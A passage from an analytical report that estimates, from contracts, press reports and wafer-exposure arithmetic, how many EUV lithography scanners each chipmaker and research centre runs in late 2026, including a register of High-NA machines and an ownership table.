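The number of EUV exposures TSMC's fabs have to make provides a separate check on its scanner count. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese press expected 3 nm production to reach 180,000 wafer starts a month by early in the fourth quarter of 2026, and it puts 2 nm at nearly 100,000 by the end of the year. The 3 nm figure would be a rise from the second quarter, for which TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) gives 160,000 to 175,000. The newsletter Global Semi Research gives a higher figure of 200,000 for 2026.

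TSMC doesn't publish a wafer count for 5 nm, but its revenue allows a rough estimate. In the second quarter of 2026, 5 nm brought in 33% of wafer revenue and 3 nm 30%, according to TSMC's *台積公司2026年第二季每股盈餘新台幣27.25元* (2026). At equal prices, 5 nm output would have been 10% higher than 3 nm output, or about 184,000 wafers a month. Because 5 nm wafers are presumably cheaper, the true number should be larger. But the 3 nm wafers sold that quarter had entered the fab months earlier, when capacity was smaller, which lowers the estimate. The calculation below uses 180,000, which could easily be wrong by 30,000.

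The number of EUV layers in each process is uncertain. In 2020, Tom's Hardware reported up to 14 for TSMC's 5 nm process, well below the roughly 20 that ASML projected for 5 nm logic in general. The blog Live in the Future, citing WikiChip, gives about 25 layers for the original 3 nm process, about 19 for the cheaper version that followed it, and 20 to 22 for 2 nm.

| Process | Wafer starts a month | EUV layers | Exposures a month |
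|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | 180,000 (inferred) | 14 | 2.5 million |
| 3 nm | 180,000 | 19 | 3.4 million |
| 2 nm | 100,000 | 21 | 2.1 million |
| **Total** | **460,000** | | **8.0 million** |

The total leaves out N6, an older TSMC process that uses EUV for only five layers. Even 50,000 N6 wafers a month would add just 250,000 exposures.

If TSMC had 180 scanners, each would have to expose about 1,490 wafers a day. That is quite believable, since the world average was 1,080 per running scanner in 2022 and newer machines are faster. The figure nearly matches the old planning rule of 1,500 a day for a whole fab, but this is mostly a coincidence because the rule dates from much slower machines.

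If TSMC's scanners average 2,000 wafers a day, it needs only 134 of them for this output. One reason to expect a high average is that in 2020 TSMC claimed to have processed about 60% of all EUV wafers to date with about 50% of the installed machines. That would mean its average scanner had exposed 1.5 times as many wafers as a competitor's. But some scanners do development work and others are in fabs that are still starting up, which raises the number needed. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports that TSMC planned to begin 2 nm production at five fab phases within a year. A new phase needs scanners for every EUV layer well before it reaches full output. Layers that need more than one exposure would also raise the requirement.

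Uncertainty in the inputs alone produces a wide range of estimates. For example, SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, cites forecasts of 80,000 to 140,000 wafers a month for 2 nm. Low figures for all three processes give a total of 6.7 million exposures a month, and high figures give 12.1 million. If each scanner handles 1,500 wafers a day, TSMC would need 148 scanners in the low case and 268 in the high case. The check therefore rules out a fleet of 80, because each scanner would have to handle over 3,300 wafers a day on the central figures, but it can't distinguish a fleet of 160 from one of 200.

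### Range and main uncertainty

The estimate of 180 depends mainly on three inputs. The figure for the fleet at the end of 2023 could be off by about 12 machines, since industry sources said only "more than 100" and 56% of all newer machines shipped would be 123. An error of ten percentage points in TSMC's share of 2024 and 2025 sales changes the result by nine machines, and an error of 15 points in its 2026 share changes it by six. If these errors are independent, they combine to about 16, so 160 to 200 is a reasonable range for the number of scanners TSMC will have running in December 2026. The upper end is close to the 197 that TSMC would have if it had kept its 56% share.

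The main uncertainty is how many of the roughly 130 scanners ASML sold between January 2024 and mid-August 2026 went to TSMC. A change of ten percentage points in TSMC's share of those sales would change its total by about 13 machines. The range would narrow to a few machines if TSMC published a new figure for its share of the world's installed EUV scanners, even rounded to a whole per cent, and said which scanners it counts as installed.

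## How many scanners Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron own

SK Hynix probably has about 30 EUV scanners running in late 2026, Samsung about 75 and Micron about eight. Together, these make up almost a third of the world's fleet. The SK Hynix estimate is the most reliable of the three, because the company has announced the value of its two large EUV orders and the Korean press reported a count of its scanners in the time between them. Samsung's number is mostly what remains after subtracting everyone else's scanners from the world total, and it could be off by 25. Reports on Micron give the dates its scanners arrived but not how many it has.

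All three companies make DRAM. Samsung also makes logic chips, both for itself and as a foundry for other companies.

### SK Hynix's two contracts

South Korea requires listed companies to disclose very large purchases, and SK Hynix's latest EUV order was big enough to qualify, according to heise's *EUV Lithography*. The company first announced such an order in February 2021, for scanners worth 4.75 trillion won ($4.29 billion). Aju News reported that ASML would deliver them by the end of 2025.

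The second announcement came on 24 March 2026. Seok reported for the Korean news site DigitalToday that SK Hynix had agreed to pay €6,913.4 million (11.95 trillion won) for scanners arriving in stages until 31 December 2027. The company's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its American share sale, gives the same cost and delivery date. SK Hynix may also have made smaller purchases that it didn't have to announce.

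The announcements give a value and a deadline, so outsiders have to work out the number of machines themselves:

machines = H + (V × (1 − s) − H × P₂) ÷ P₁

V is the value of the contract, and s is the share that pays for installation and other extras. H is the number of High-NA machines in the order, P₁ is the price of a Low-NA machine, and P₂ is the price of a High-NA machine. The company publishes only V.

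### Testing the method on the 2021 contract

The 2021 contract has ended, so it shows how well this method works. The Elec, a Korean trade publication, priced a scanner at 150 to 170 billion won. Dividing the contract's 4.75 trillion won by that gives 28 to 32 machines, but The Elec expected SK Hynix to buy fewer than 20, presumably because the sum included installation. The newspaper Business Korea estimated 24, according to Baseonchip's *SK Hynix to Pay ASML $4.3B Over Five Years for EUV Machines*. That is 198 billion won each, close to the €149 million that ASML was charging in late 2020.

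In September 2025 the Korean newspaper ETNews reported that SK Hynix had around 20 scanners, including some for research. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Doubling EUV Fleet by 2027* (2025) repeated the figure. SK Hynix had two research scanners before the 2021 contract and later upgraded them for production, so only about 18 had arrived since, with three months of the contract left. Dividing the contract's value by The Elec's price per scanner would have overstated the purchase by more than half, and Business Korea's estimate was about a third too high.

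Rising prices probably account for much of the error. ASML's average Low-NA price had reached €233 million by the first half of 2025, so a five-year contract signed in 2021 would buy fewer machines than 2021 prices suggest. SK Hynix had also just installed a High-NA scanner, which costs far more. If the company left part of the 4.75 trillion won unspent, the method was more accurate than this comparison suggests.

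### How many machines €6.9 billion buys

Seok reports that the 2026 sum also includes installation, modification and the other new machinery needed to run the scanners. Asia Economy's *SK hynix to Introduce 12 Trillion Won Worth of ASML EUV Equipment* also mentions installation and modification costs. Neither article gives the share of the total that goes to these extras. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. The €231 million is ASML's average Low-NA price in the first half of 2026, and the High-NA machines cost €396 million each.

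| Low-NA price | Share for installation and extras | High-NA machines | Total machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| €173 million | None | 0 | 40 |
| €231 million | None | 0 | 30 |
| €231 million | 10% | 0 | 27 |
| €231 million | 20% | 0 | 24 |
| €231 million | 10% | 2 | 25 or 26 |
| €250 million | 10% | 0 | 25 |

Most published estimates match the second row. Reuters quotes the brokerage Bernstein, which counted 30 machines in the order and had previously forecast 26. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix places record $8 billion order for ASML EUV lithography machines* also gives up to 30. These estimates leave no money for installation unless SK Hynix got a discount, which is possible because this is the largest EUV order any customer has disclosed.

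*Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026* (Chen, 2026) assumes about 40 machines, which is almost certainly too many. That number would require a price of €173 million per machine, a quarter below ASML's average.

The last row allows for price increases. *存储双雄争夺EUV光刻机 以支撑先进DRAM扩产 单家投资上限接近千亿* (2026), Eastmoney's Chinese summary of Korean press reports, says that ASML's higher prices will begin to show in 2027, but SK Hynix may have fixed the prices it will pay in March.

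A reasonable estimate is 27 machines, with a range of 24 to 30. The 10% for installation is a guess. The error should be smaller than in 2021 because this contract runs for less than two years, leaving less time for prices to change.

Chen used his count of 40 machines to estimate how fast EUV scanners work. He assumed that half of them would process 100,000 wafers a month with five EUV layers each, or 833 wafers a day per machine. He concluded that the scanners were running at less than about 50 wafers an hour. With half of 27 machines, the same calculation gives about 1,230 wafers a day per machine, somewhat above the 2022 world average. Much of the apparent slowness therefore comes from counting too many machines.

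He also wondered whether the filing was wrong, partly because it named ASML's Korean subsidiary as the seller and because SK Hynix had not announced a matching expansion. But the subsidiary handles ASML's sales in South Korea, according to Seok, and the July prospectus confirms the purchase. It also describes new factory space: an extension in Cheongju called M15X, which began processing wafers in early 2026, and a first fab in Yongin, whose first cleanroom should open in early 2027.

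The new fab in Yongin can't use many of the scanners at first. Wang (2026) reports in *SK Hynix reportedly starts ordering equipment for Yongin fab* that the first equipment orders there are for about 20,000 wafers a month, which would require one or two scanners. Most of the others are probably for M15X and for converting existing lines to newer types of DRAM.

### SK Hynix in late 2026

| Date | Scanners | Source | Basis |
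|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 2 owned | The Elec | Research machines upgraded for production |
| February 2021 | Fewer than 20 ordered | The Elec | Contract value |
| 2021 | 24 ordered | Business Korea, via Baseonchip | Contract value |
| September 2025 | About 20 owned | ETNews, via TrendForce | Unnamed sources |
| September 2025 | About 20 more planned by 2027 | ETNews, via TrendForce | Unnamed sources |
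| March 2026 | 30 ordered | Bernstein, via Reuters | Analyst's estimate |
| March 2026 | About 40 ordered | Chen | Contract value |

The March 2026 order is probably a larger version of the plan that ETNews reported in September 2025, so the total by the end of 2027 is likely to be about 50 scanners. Adding both the order and the plan to the 20 existing scanners would probably count some scanners twice and give 67.

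If the 27 scanners arrive at an even pace from March 2026 to December 2027, about six will arrive by mid-August 2026, early enough to be running in December. SK Hynix probably also received about two between the press count and the new contract, based on the pace of deliveries under the old contract. Added to the press count, these bring the total to 28. However, South Korea took about half of ASML's sales outside China in early 2026, so deliveries to SK Hynix may have started quickly. A fair estimate for December is about 30 running scanners, with a range of 25 to 36.

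### Samsung's orders and the last useful count

Samsung's EUV orders have mostly become public through the Korean press. Its assets are several times larger than SK Hynix's, so an order of the same size is a much smaller share of them. This may explain why Samsung has not had to announce its orders the way SK Hynix has.

Samsung's reported orders are hard to add up because they overlap. SemiMedia's *Samsung orders 15 EUV machines from ASML to strengthen its foundry business* (2019) valued the order at 3 trillion won, with delivery over three years. Three months later, SemiMedia reported a contract for about 20 machines, worth $3.38 billion and due within two years. It said this was higher than Samsung's October plan, so the second order probably replaced the first. Samsung then ordered about 20 more in late 2020, when its chief, Lee Jae-yong, visited ASML.

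*Samsung to ramp up EUV scanners to take on foundry leader TSMC* (Hwang and Lee, 2021) reports that last order and cites industry officials who said in March 2021 that Samsung had 25 scanners, about half as many as TSMC. This fits ASML's deliveries. ASML had shipped 92 of its newer scanners by the end of that month, enough for 25 at Samsung, 50 at TSMC and 17 elsewhere. If Samsung was still waiting for all 20 of the new machines, it would have had about 45 once they arrived, probably in 2022 or 2023.

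| Date | Scanners | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 15 ordered | SemiMedia | Korean press reports |
| January 2020 | About 20 ordered, probably including the 15 | SemiMedia | Herald Business newspaper |
| Late 2020 | About 20 ordered | Hwang and Lee | Industry officials |
| March 2021 | 25 owned | Hwang and Lee | Industry officials |

The best available method for 2026 is subtraction, which requires a figure for Intel. The ETNews report suggests about 40, because it said that SK Hynix would equal or overtake Intel with about that many scanners. The calculation below assumes 40 for Intel and ten for Rapidus and the research centres.

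| Owner | Running in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| World | 351 |
| TSMC | −180 |
| SK Hynix | −30 |
| Micron | −8 |
| Intel, Rapidus and research centres | −50 |
| **Left for Samsung** | **83** |

This method is weak because any error in the other figures ends up in Samsung's number. If TSMC has 200 scanners, for example, Samsung's count drops to 63. The result also can't be used to check the world total, because the method forces the owners' counts to add up to that total.

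Some evidence also suggests that 83 is too high. About 77 of the scanners that started work between the end of 2023 and December 2026 went to buyers other than TSMC. To grow from 45 to 83, Samsung would have had to buy half of them while its foundry business was losing money. A figure of 75 seems more likely, with a range of 55 to 100. The lower end applies if Samsung had about 45 scanners in 2023 and has since bought few for its foundry.

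### An order that is too new to count

Samsung's latest big order won't affect the 2026 fleet, because the company plans to start installing the tools in the second quarter of 2027. Newsquawk's *Samsung Electronics (005930 KS) has reportedly ordered about 70 lithography tools* says the order includes around 20 EUV scanners for the first phase of P5, a new fab in Pyeongtaek. The fab will make 1c DRAM and HBM4, the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked DRAM chips that supply data to AI processors.

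The order also shows that a contract's value can give the wrong scanner count. The Technology Express' *Samsung Lands $7.4B EUV Deal for AI Chip Fab Expansion* assigns the whole price of over 10 trillion won to nearly 20 EUV machines. That is at least 500 billion won each, but a Low-NA scanner cost about 400 billion won at the exchange rate in SK Hynix's filing. The total is more plausible if it also covers the 50 or so cheaper DUV machines. Dividing it by 400 billion won would give about 25 EUV scanners instead of nearly 20.

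An order that includes High-NA machines contains fewer scanners than its value suggests, because they cost more than Low-NA machines. Samsung agreed to pay 1.1 trillion won for two High-NA machines, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Purchasing Two ASML High-NA EUV Tools for Mass Production* (2025). The same money would buy nearly three Low-NA scanners.

### Samsung's memory scanners

In the early years, the press could still count Samsung's memory scanners separately. Woo reported in *Lee Jae-yong's Effort on EUV... Samsung Electronics to Double DRAM EUV Process* that the company had three EUV machines for DRAM in 2020 and planned to add three in 2021, for a total of six. Samsung's whole fleet was 25 in March 2021 and growing, and most of the others were presumably for logic.

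Since then, it has become harder to tell how Samsung divides its scanners between its foundry and DRAM. A scanner prints whatever pattern is on the mask, so the same machine can expose both logic and DRAM wafers. Samsung's January 2020 order covered both businesses, and the reports did not break it down. If the foundry has too little work, Samsung could also switch some of its scanner time to DRAM without buying or moving a machine.

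Samsung's output gives a very rough idea of how many scanners it uses for memory. If Samsung makes a third of the 1.7 million DRAM wafers a month that ASML forecast for 2025, half of them use EUV, and each of those needs four exposures, it needs about 1.1 million exposures a month. That would take 14 scanners at 2,640 wafers a day each, or 21 at 1,760. Samsung would then use 15 to 20 of its roughly 75 scanners for memory, and the 20 for P5 would about double that number. All three assumptions could be well off.

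When Samsung's logic and memory businesses use the same scanner, it counts as a memory scanner only for the share of its working time spent on memory, and that share can change from week to week. A census should therefore record the owner and site of each Samsung scanner and estimate the split between logic and memory separately.

### Micron

Micron was the last of the three to adopt EUV. In May 2022 DIGITIMES reported that the company would begin installing EUV tools at its DRAM plant in Taichung, Taiwan, later that year. Clarke confirms in *Micron to make 1-gamma DRAMs in Japan, Taiwan* that it did, and describes the tools as production equipment.

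Micron had EUV scanners in Taichung from 2022, but it took about three years to use EUV in volume production. It first tried the scanners on two existing generations of DRAM, replacing some of the DUV steps until the EUV versions yielded as many working chips. Tom's Hardware's *Micron is the last memory maker to join the EUV party* reports that Micron then began pilot production of the next generation, 1γ, in Hiroshima and planned volume production for 2025. TechInsights' *Micron D1γ 16 Gb DDR5 DRAM*, an analysis of a finished chip, calls 1γ Micron's first production DRAM made with EUV. An estimate of Micron's scanner count based on its EUV output before 2025 would have missed the scanners in Taichung.

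Micron ranked fifth among EUV scanner owners at the end of 2024, according to ETNews. It was behind SK Hynix, which had no more than about 20 scanners, so Micron had fewer than about 20. It may have had far fewer, because its 1γ process has a single EUV layer and needs only one or two scanners for every 100,000 wafers a month.

Micron needs more than that in practice because it has two EUV plants in different countries and would want a spare at each. It also needs machines for developing the next generation. Two or three scanners at each plant and a few for development make about eight, with a range of 4 to 15. An announcement from Micron could replace this estimate.

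### How the AI boom is moving scanners towards memory

Memory makers accounted for 35% of ASML's system sales in the third quarter of 2025, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025). Their share rose to 51% by the first quarter of 2026. Eastmoney reports that it was 46% in the third quarter, still well above the level of a year earlier.

The main cause is demand for HBM and other DRAM in AI data centres. Memory makers need more EUV capacity because they are starting more wafers and because each new generation of DRAM needs more EUV layers. For example, an SK Hynix line that moves from 1a to 1c DRAM needs five or six times as much EUV capacity to produce the same number of wafers.

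Like ASML's sales by country, these figures are only a rough guide to EUV, since they include DUV machines and Chinese buyers. If memory makers took 45% of the roughly 40 scanners that will start operating between May and December 2026, they would gain about 18, equal to 5% of the world's fleet. The boom is therefore changing the mix of buyers much faster than the ownership of the fleet.

Even so, ownership shares from 2023 are now out of date. Applying the 56% that Liang and Ke reported for TSMC to today's world fleet would overstate the company's count by about 17 scanners. If the scanners under SK Hynix's 2021 contract arrived at an even pace, it had about 13 at the end of 2023, or 6% of the 202 then running. Applying that share to today's world fleet gives 23 scanners instead of 30, a smaller error than TSMC's in number but a larger one relative to the company's own fleet.

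The gap will widen in 2027. ASML's plans imply about 420 running scanners worldwide at the end of that year, and SK Hynix should have about 44 of them, compared with 27 if its share had stayed at its 2023 level. Samsung's share could also rise once the P5 scanners are running, but its total depends partly on how many machines its foundry buys, so a memory boom affects it less directly.

Reports of further orders are harder to use. According to Eastmoney, the Korean press reported in November 2026 that Samsung and SK Hynix were each considering EUV orders of up to 20 trillion won. At 400 billion won a machine, that is up to 50 scanners each, or about half of what ASML plans to build in 2027 and 2028 combined. Installation costs and higher prices would lower the number to perhaps 40 each.

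Delivery times have reportedly doubled, and both companies are thinking of ordering early to secure a place in the queue. *New Fabs Line Up One After Another* (Choi, 2026) had reported in August that EUV orders were secured through 2028. *Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans* (Nam, 2026) adds that ASML's customers are showing interest in orders for 2029 and 2030. Some of the scanners in the next big Korean order may therefore not be built for three or four years.

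## How many scanners Intel, Rapidus and research centres own

About 43 of the EUV scanners running in late 2026 probably belong to Intel, Rapidus and a few research centres. Intel has most of them, perhaps 38, but that estimate is based on only a few sightings and plans. High-NA scanners are much easier to trace, whoever owns them. Public sources identify the holder of eight of the 14 that ASML had delivered or set up by September 2026.

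### Intel's three EUV sites

Intel was slow to adopt EUV, which analysts partly blame for years of delays to its chips, according to CNBC's *Inside Intel's new Arizona fab, where the chipmaker's fate hangs in the balance* (2025). Intel now runs EUV scanners in Oregon, Ireland and Arizona.

Intel told CNBC that its new Arizona fab, Fab 52, would have at least 15 EUV machines. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Fab 52 is bigger and better equipped than TSMC's Arizona facilities* gives 15 as the minimum for the whole Arizona campus, which includes the unfinished Fab 62. TrendForce's *Intel Fab 52 Reportedly Rivals TSMC Arizona Phase 1 and 2 Combined* (2025) applies the figure to Fab 52, as CNBC does.

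The fab's planned output also supports CNBC's version. Intel designed Fab 52 for about 40,000 wafer starts a month. At 20 to 25 exposures per wafer and 2,640 exposures a day per scanner, the fab needs 10 to 13 scanners, so 15 would include a few spares. If two fabs of that size shared 15 scanners, each scanner would have to make 3,600 to 4,400 exposures a day. That is possible only if Intel's newest process, 18A, uses fewer EUV exposures than other advanced logic or if the scanners have unusually high daily output.

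Tom's Hardware, citing an online observer, reported only four Low-NA machines there in December 2025, far fewer than 15: three NXE:3600Ds and an NXE:3800E. In January, *Intel ups tool spending, confirms high-NA at 14A* (van Gerven, 2026) reported that Intel was moving money from cleanrooms to tools. If the other 11 arrive at an even pace by the end of 2027, three or four came early enough to be running in December 2026, for a total of about eight. Fab 62 probably adds none yet, because Intel only began installing tools there in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*.

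The best evidence for Oregon is an eyewitness account in More Than Moore's *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*. On a tour of the D1X development fab in April 2024, the writer saw five Low-NA scanners running and learned of at least a dozen more "set for the facility as a whole". That implies an eventual total of at least 17, but Intel cut its spending after a very bad 2024, so 14 is a more cautious estimate.

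Ireland is the hardest of the three to estimate. Intel announced the first EUV light at its Irish plant, Fab 34, but has not said how many scanners the plant has. If the fab starts 30,000 wafers a month and each wafer needs 20 exposures, it would need 11 scanners, or 12 with a spare. This assumes that each scanner runs at half the rated speed of an NXE:3600D, the standard model when the fab opened in 2023. The number of wafer starts is a guess, so the actual count could be much higher or lower.

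DCD's *ASML’s revenue share drops to zero percent in Europe* reports that ASML's sales in Europe fell to zero for at least part of one recent year, so Intel's Irish fleet has probably not grown steadily. It may grow soon, since The Next Web's *Intel is putting 5 billion euros into Ireland* reports that Intel will spend most of that sum by the end of 2027, partly on new equipment.

| Site | Low-NA scanners running, December 2026 | Range | Basis |
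|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon, D1X | 14 | 9–19 | Five seen in 2024, at least 12 more planned |
| Ireland, Fab 34 | 12 | 6–18 | Assumed output |
| Arizona, Fab 52 | 8 | 4–12 | Four reported in 2025, at least 15 planned |
| **Total** | **34** | **25–43** | |

Intel also has three High-NA scanners and perhaps a fourth, which brings its total to about 38, with a range of 29 to 47. ETNews implies a figure of about 40, which is within that range.

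The world fleet provides another rough check on Intel's count. Of the 202 newer scanners running at the end of 2023, TSMC had about 113, Samsung perhaps 45 and SK Hynix about 13, which leaves 31 for everyone else. If Micron and the research centres had six of those, Intel had 25. Adding eight in Arizona and four High-NA machines would bring Intel's total to 37. This is close to the earlier estimate, but partly by luck, since the figure of 45 for Samsung could easily be off by ten.

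### Did Intel leave any scanners idle?

There seems to be no public record of Intel leaving an EUV scanner idle or moving one between fabs. The closest case is a lithography machine that Intel flew from Oregon to Ireland as the first big tool for Fab 34. Intel says this was a resist track, which works alongside a scanner, coating wafers before exposure and developing them afterwards. Someone who read the news carelessly could easily record it in a census as a relocated scanner.

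Most of the scanners seen in Intel's new Fab 52 in late 2025 were NXE:3600Ds, three in all, even though ASML had begun shipping the faster NXE:3800E in 2024. Intel may have bought the older scanners early and stored them until the building was ready, or moved them from another site. They could equally be late deliveries. Their serial numbers would show which explanation is right.

### Why published guesses differ

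Some circulating estimates of Intel's EUV scanner count come from chatbots. In a 2026 thread on the SemiWiki forum, *Intel Foundry is way behind TSMC, but the goal is #2*, one participant posted an estimate from Google's Gemini of 40 to 45 scanners. Another posted a range of 30 to 50, apparently from Perplexity, an AI search engine.

Such a number depends heavily on the assumed wafer output. Gemini's estimate is based on Fab 34 starting 75,000 wafers a month, with 15 EUV layers per wafer and 100,000 exposures a month per scanner. This gives about 11 scanners, or 15 to 18 after allowing for maintenance and repeated work. A forum member replied that the fab does not run 75,000 wafers. At half that output, the same method gives eight or nine scanners at most.

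Gemini also listed ASML's "shipping logs" as a source, but ASML does not publish deliveries by customer. It placed Intel's first EXE:5200B in Arizona, then changed its answer to Oregon after forum members objected. When another participant asked Gemini where Intel's tools were going, it cited the forum thread. Anyone who later asks a chatbot for Intel's total may therefore get the forum's guesses, which would look like confirmation.

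In the thread's breakdown of about 310 machines, TSMC has 175 to 185, Samsung 65 to 70 and Intel 40 to 45. These figures are close to the estimates here but add little support for them, because the chatbot that produced them probably drew on the same press reports.

A better method is to track the value of Dutch exports to each American state. One forum member wrote that stock analysts do this and that their results matched what his contacts told him. It should work well for Oregon, where Intel is apparently the only buyer of EUV scanners, and less well for Arizona, where TSMC buys them too.

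### Rapidus and the research centres

Rapidus has announced one scanner, an NXE:3800E at Chitose. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #ASML* describes it as the first of that model in Japan. Rapidus plans to begin mass production in 2027, so it has probably received others since.

ASML's sales in Japan put a loose upper limit on how many scanners Rapidus could have bought. Japan had reached 5% of the company's total sales by September 2026, according to TECH+'s *ASMLジャパン設立25周年、日本市場の売上高が全体の5％に到達 高NA EUVと700人体制で次の成長へ* (2026). Five percent of ASML's 2025 revenue would be €1.6 billion a year, enough for seven Low-NA scanners, but that also has to cover service, DUV machines and anything Micron buys for Hiroshima. A fair guess is that Rapidus has three scanners running, with a range of one to six.

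The Albany complex is assembling a High-NA scanner, which More Than Moore reports will mainly be leased to IBM. A register would therefore need separate fields for owner and user. TechPowerUp reports a proposal for $825 million of federal money for an EUV research centre at Albany, but such a budget also pays for staff and buildings, so it can't be converted into a number of scanners.

| Holder | Machine | Date | State | Source |
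|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidus, Chitose | NXE:3800E | Delivered December 2024 | Installed | Rapidus, TechPowerUp |
| ASML and imec, Veldhoven | EXE:5000 | 2024 | Installed | van Gerven, TechPowerUp |
| Albany NanoTech, New York | High-NA, model unconfirmed | Parts arrived by July 2026 | In assembly | Hess, More Than Moore |
| GlobalFoundries | Two early scanners | Sold by 2020 | None left | Cutress |

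The table lists no Low-NA scanner for imec's own cleanroom in Leuven or for Albany. Both centres have worked on EUV since 2006, so each presumably has a later machine. The estimate includes one for each, with a range of zero to five for all research centres together. It excludes ASML's own development machines.

### Every High-NA scanner

High-NA scanners are the best test of whether outsiders can build a complete register, because there are few of them, ASML reports their sales separately, and chipmakers like to announce them.

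According to van Gerven's July 2025 account, ASML had by then set up five EXE:5000s: two at Intel, one each at TSMC and Samsung, and one in the laboratory it shares with imec. It had also shipped the first EXE:5200B, almost certainly to Intel, and More Than Moore has since reported that Intel accepted it at D1X in late 2025. TrendForce's *ASML Advances High-NA EUV Toward HVM as 10 Systems Reportedly Go Live* (2026) also reports an EXE:5200B at SK Hynix's M16 fab.

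Van Gerven reported that by early September 2026, ten High-NA scanners were running at four customers and three more were in transit or being assembled. The four customers are presumably Intel, TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. If so, the laboratory machine is an eleventh running scanner.

Intel's *Press Kit* documents the first of the company's two early machines, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel has processed 30,000 wafers with High-NA EUV chipmaking tool* confirms that both were in use by early 2025. TechPowerUp places the second machine in Portland, while Tom's Hardware places both near Hillsboro, a Portland suburb. Both descriptions refer to the same site, but someone compiling a list from headlines could count an extra machine.

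| No. | Model | Holder and site | Delivered or installed | State, September 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EXE:5000 | Intel, D1X, Oregon | Shipped December 2023, assembled April 2024 | Installed | Intel |
| 2 | EXE:5000 | ASML and imec, Veldhoven | 2024 | Installed | van Gerven |
| 3 | EXE:5000 | Intel, D1X, Oregon | 2024 | Installed | Tom's Hardware |
| 4 | EXE:5000 | TSMC, site not announced | By July 2025 | Installed | van Gerven |
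| 5 | EXE:5000 | Samsung, probably Hwaseong | By July 2025 | Installed | van Gerven, TechPowerUp |
| 6 | EXE:5200B | Intel, D1X, Oregon | Shipped by July 2025 | Installed | More Than Moore |
| 7 | EXE:5200B | SK Hynix, M16 | Second half of 2025 | Installed | TrendForce |
| 8–11 | Unknown | Intel, TSMC, Samsung or SK Hynix | Probably 2026 | Installed | van Gerven |
| 12 | Unconfirmed | Albany NanoTech, New York | Parts arrived by July 2026 | In assembly | Hess |
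| 13–14 | Unknown | Unknown | 2026 | In transit or in assembly | van Gerven |

The two High-NA machines that Samsung ordered could be among numbers 8 to 11. Any of the four could also be TSMC's, since its chairman has confirmed that the company bought High-NA scanners but hasn't said how many. The list also includes Albany's machine among the three that ASML was shipping or installing in September, which is an assumption.

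### Checking the list against recognised sales

By July 2025 ASML had shipped six High-NA scanners but recognised revenue from only three. Of the other three, the laboratory scanner was probably never sold, Intel was still installing its EXE:5200B, and one EXE:5000 must have been awaiting acceptance.

Recognised sales reached six by the end of 2025. The list also has six machines at customers' sites on that date (numbers 1 and 3 to 7). This suggests that the list is complete up to then, although the totals could also match if it lacks a machine and a customer accepted one late. ASML recognised three more sales in the first half of 2026, for a total of nine, and ten machines were running by September. Numbers 8 to 11 are therefore probably those three and one that a customer accepted later.

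ASML warned on its October 2025 investor call that High-NA revenue would fluctuate in the short term, according to StatementDog's transcript. There are so few machines that one late acceptance can reduce a quarter's count from two to one.

Sources give three dates for the first EXE:5200B. TrendForce's *ASML Confirms First High-NA EUV EXE:5200 Shipment, Reportedly Prepping for Intel’s 14A* (2025) reports that it had shipped and was being installed in July 2025. All About Industries' *With ASML's New EXE Generation, High-NA EUVL is Ready for Practical Use* dates the delivery to the first quarter of that year. Malik, using ASML's conference slides, gives the fourth quarter. That is too late for the delivery, because SK Hynix already had its own EXE:5200B in September, but it matches when Intel accepted the first machine, so the slides probably give the date of acceptance. The first quarter may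 be a mistake for the second.

Production figures differ even more. More Than Moore puts ASML's High-NA output at 12 to 15 machines a year. ASML recognised sales of only four in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, so that rate doesn't match deliveries and may describe planned capacity or orders. ASML expected larger shipments only from 2028, so keeping a list of the machines by hand should remain practical until then.

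Wafer counts are not enough to establish who has the unidentified machines. In September 2026 Intel announced that it had processed more than a million wafers with High-NA scanners. The world total was about 1.35 million in mid-July, so Intel processed roughly three quarters of the wafers. If all the scanners were equally busy, Intel would own seven or eight of the ten.

But Intel started earlier than the others and is the only one using High-NA for products it sells. To reach a million wafers, its three known machines would have needed to average only about 700 a day each since early 2025. Even the slower EXE:5000 is rated at the equivalent of 2,640 a day. Three machines could therefore account for Intel's output, and counting a fourth is a guess.

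### Who owns the whole fleet

The table combines the estimates for every owner except ASML. It covers both Low-NA and High-NA scanners running in December 2026.

| Owner | Running | Range | Share | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 180 | 160–200 | 51% | Published share for 2023, estimated deliveries since |
| Samsung | 75 | 55–100 | 21% | Subtraction, adjusted downwards |
| Intel | 38 | 29–47 | 11% | Sightings, plans and assumed output |
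| SK Hynix | 30 | 25–36 | 9% | Two contracts and a press count |
| Micron | 8 | 4–15 | 2% | Number of sites and EUV layers |
| Rapidus | 3 | 1–6 | 1% | One announced machine |
| Research centres | 2 | 0–5 | 1% | Assumed |
| Unassigned | 15 | −23 to 53 | 4% | World total minus the rows above |
| **World** | **351** | **325–365** | **100%** | ASML's count, plus machines started since |

The 15 unassigned scanners result from two changes to the estimates. Lowering Samsung's figure from 83 to 75 accounts for eight of them. The other seven are left over because Intel, Rapidus and the research centres now add up to 43, not the 50 allowed for them when Samsung's figure was calculated by subtraction. The table doesn't assign the 15 to Samsung because nothing shows that they belong there.

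If the errors in the other rows and the world total are independent, they combine to about 38 machines. The remainder could therefore be negative, which would mean the owners' estimates add up to more scanners than exist. Even an exact figure from Samsung would only reduce the error to about 31, because TSMC's count and the world total are each uncertain by about 20.

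## Placing the scanners by country and site

About half of the world's running EUV scanners are in Taiwan and nearly a third are in South Korea. The United States has roughly 35, Ireland perhaps a dozen, and Japan and Belgium a few between them. Outsiders can name nearly every site that has EUV scanners but can seldom tell how many each has.

### From the 2023 map to late 2026

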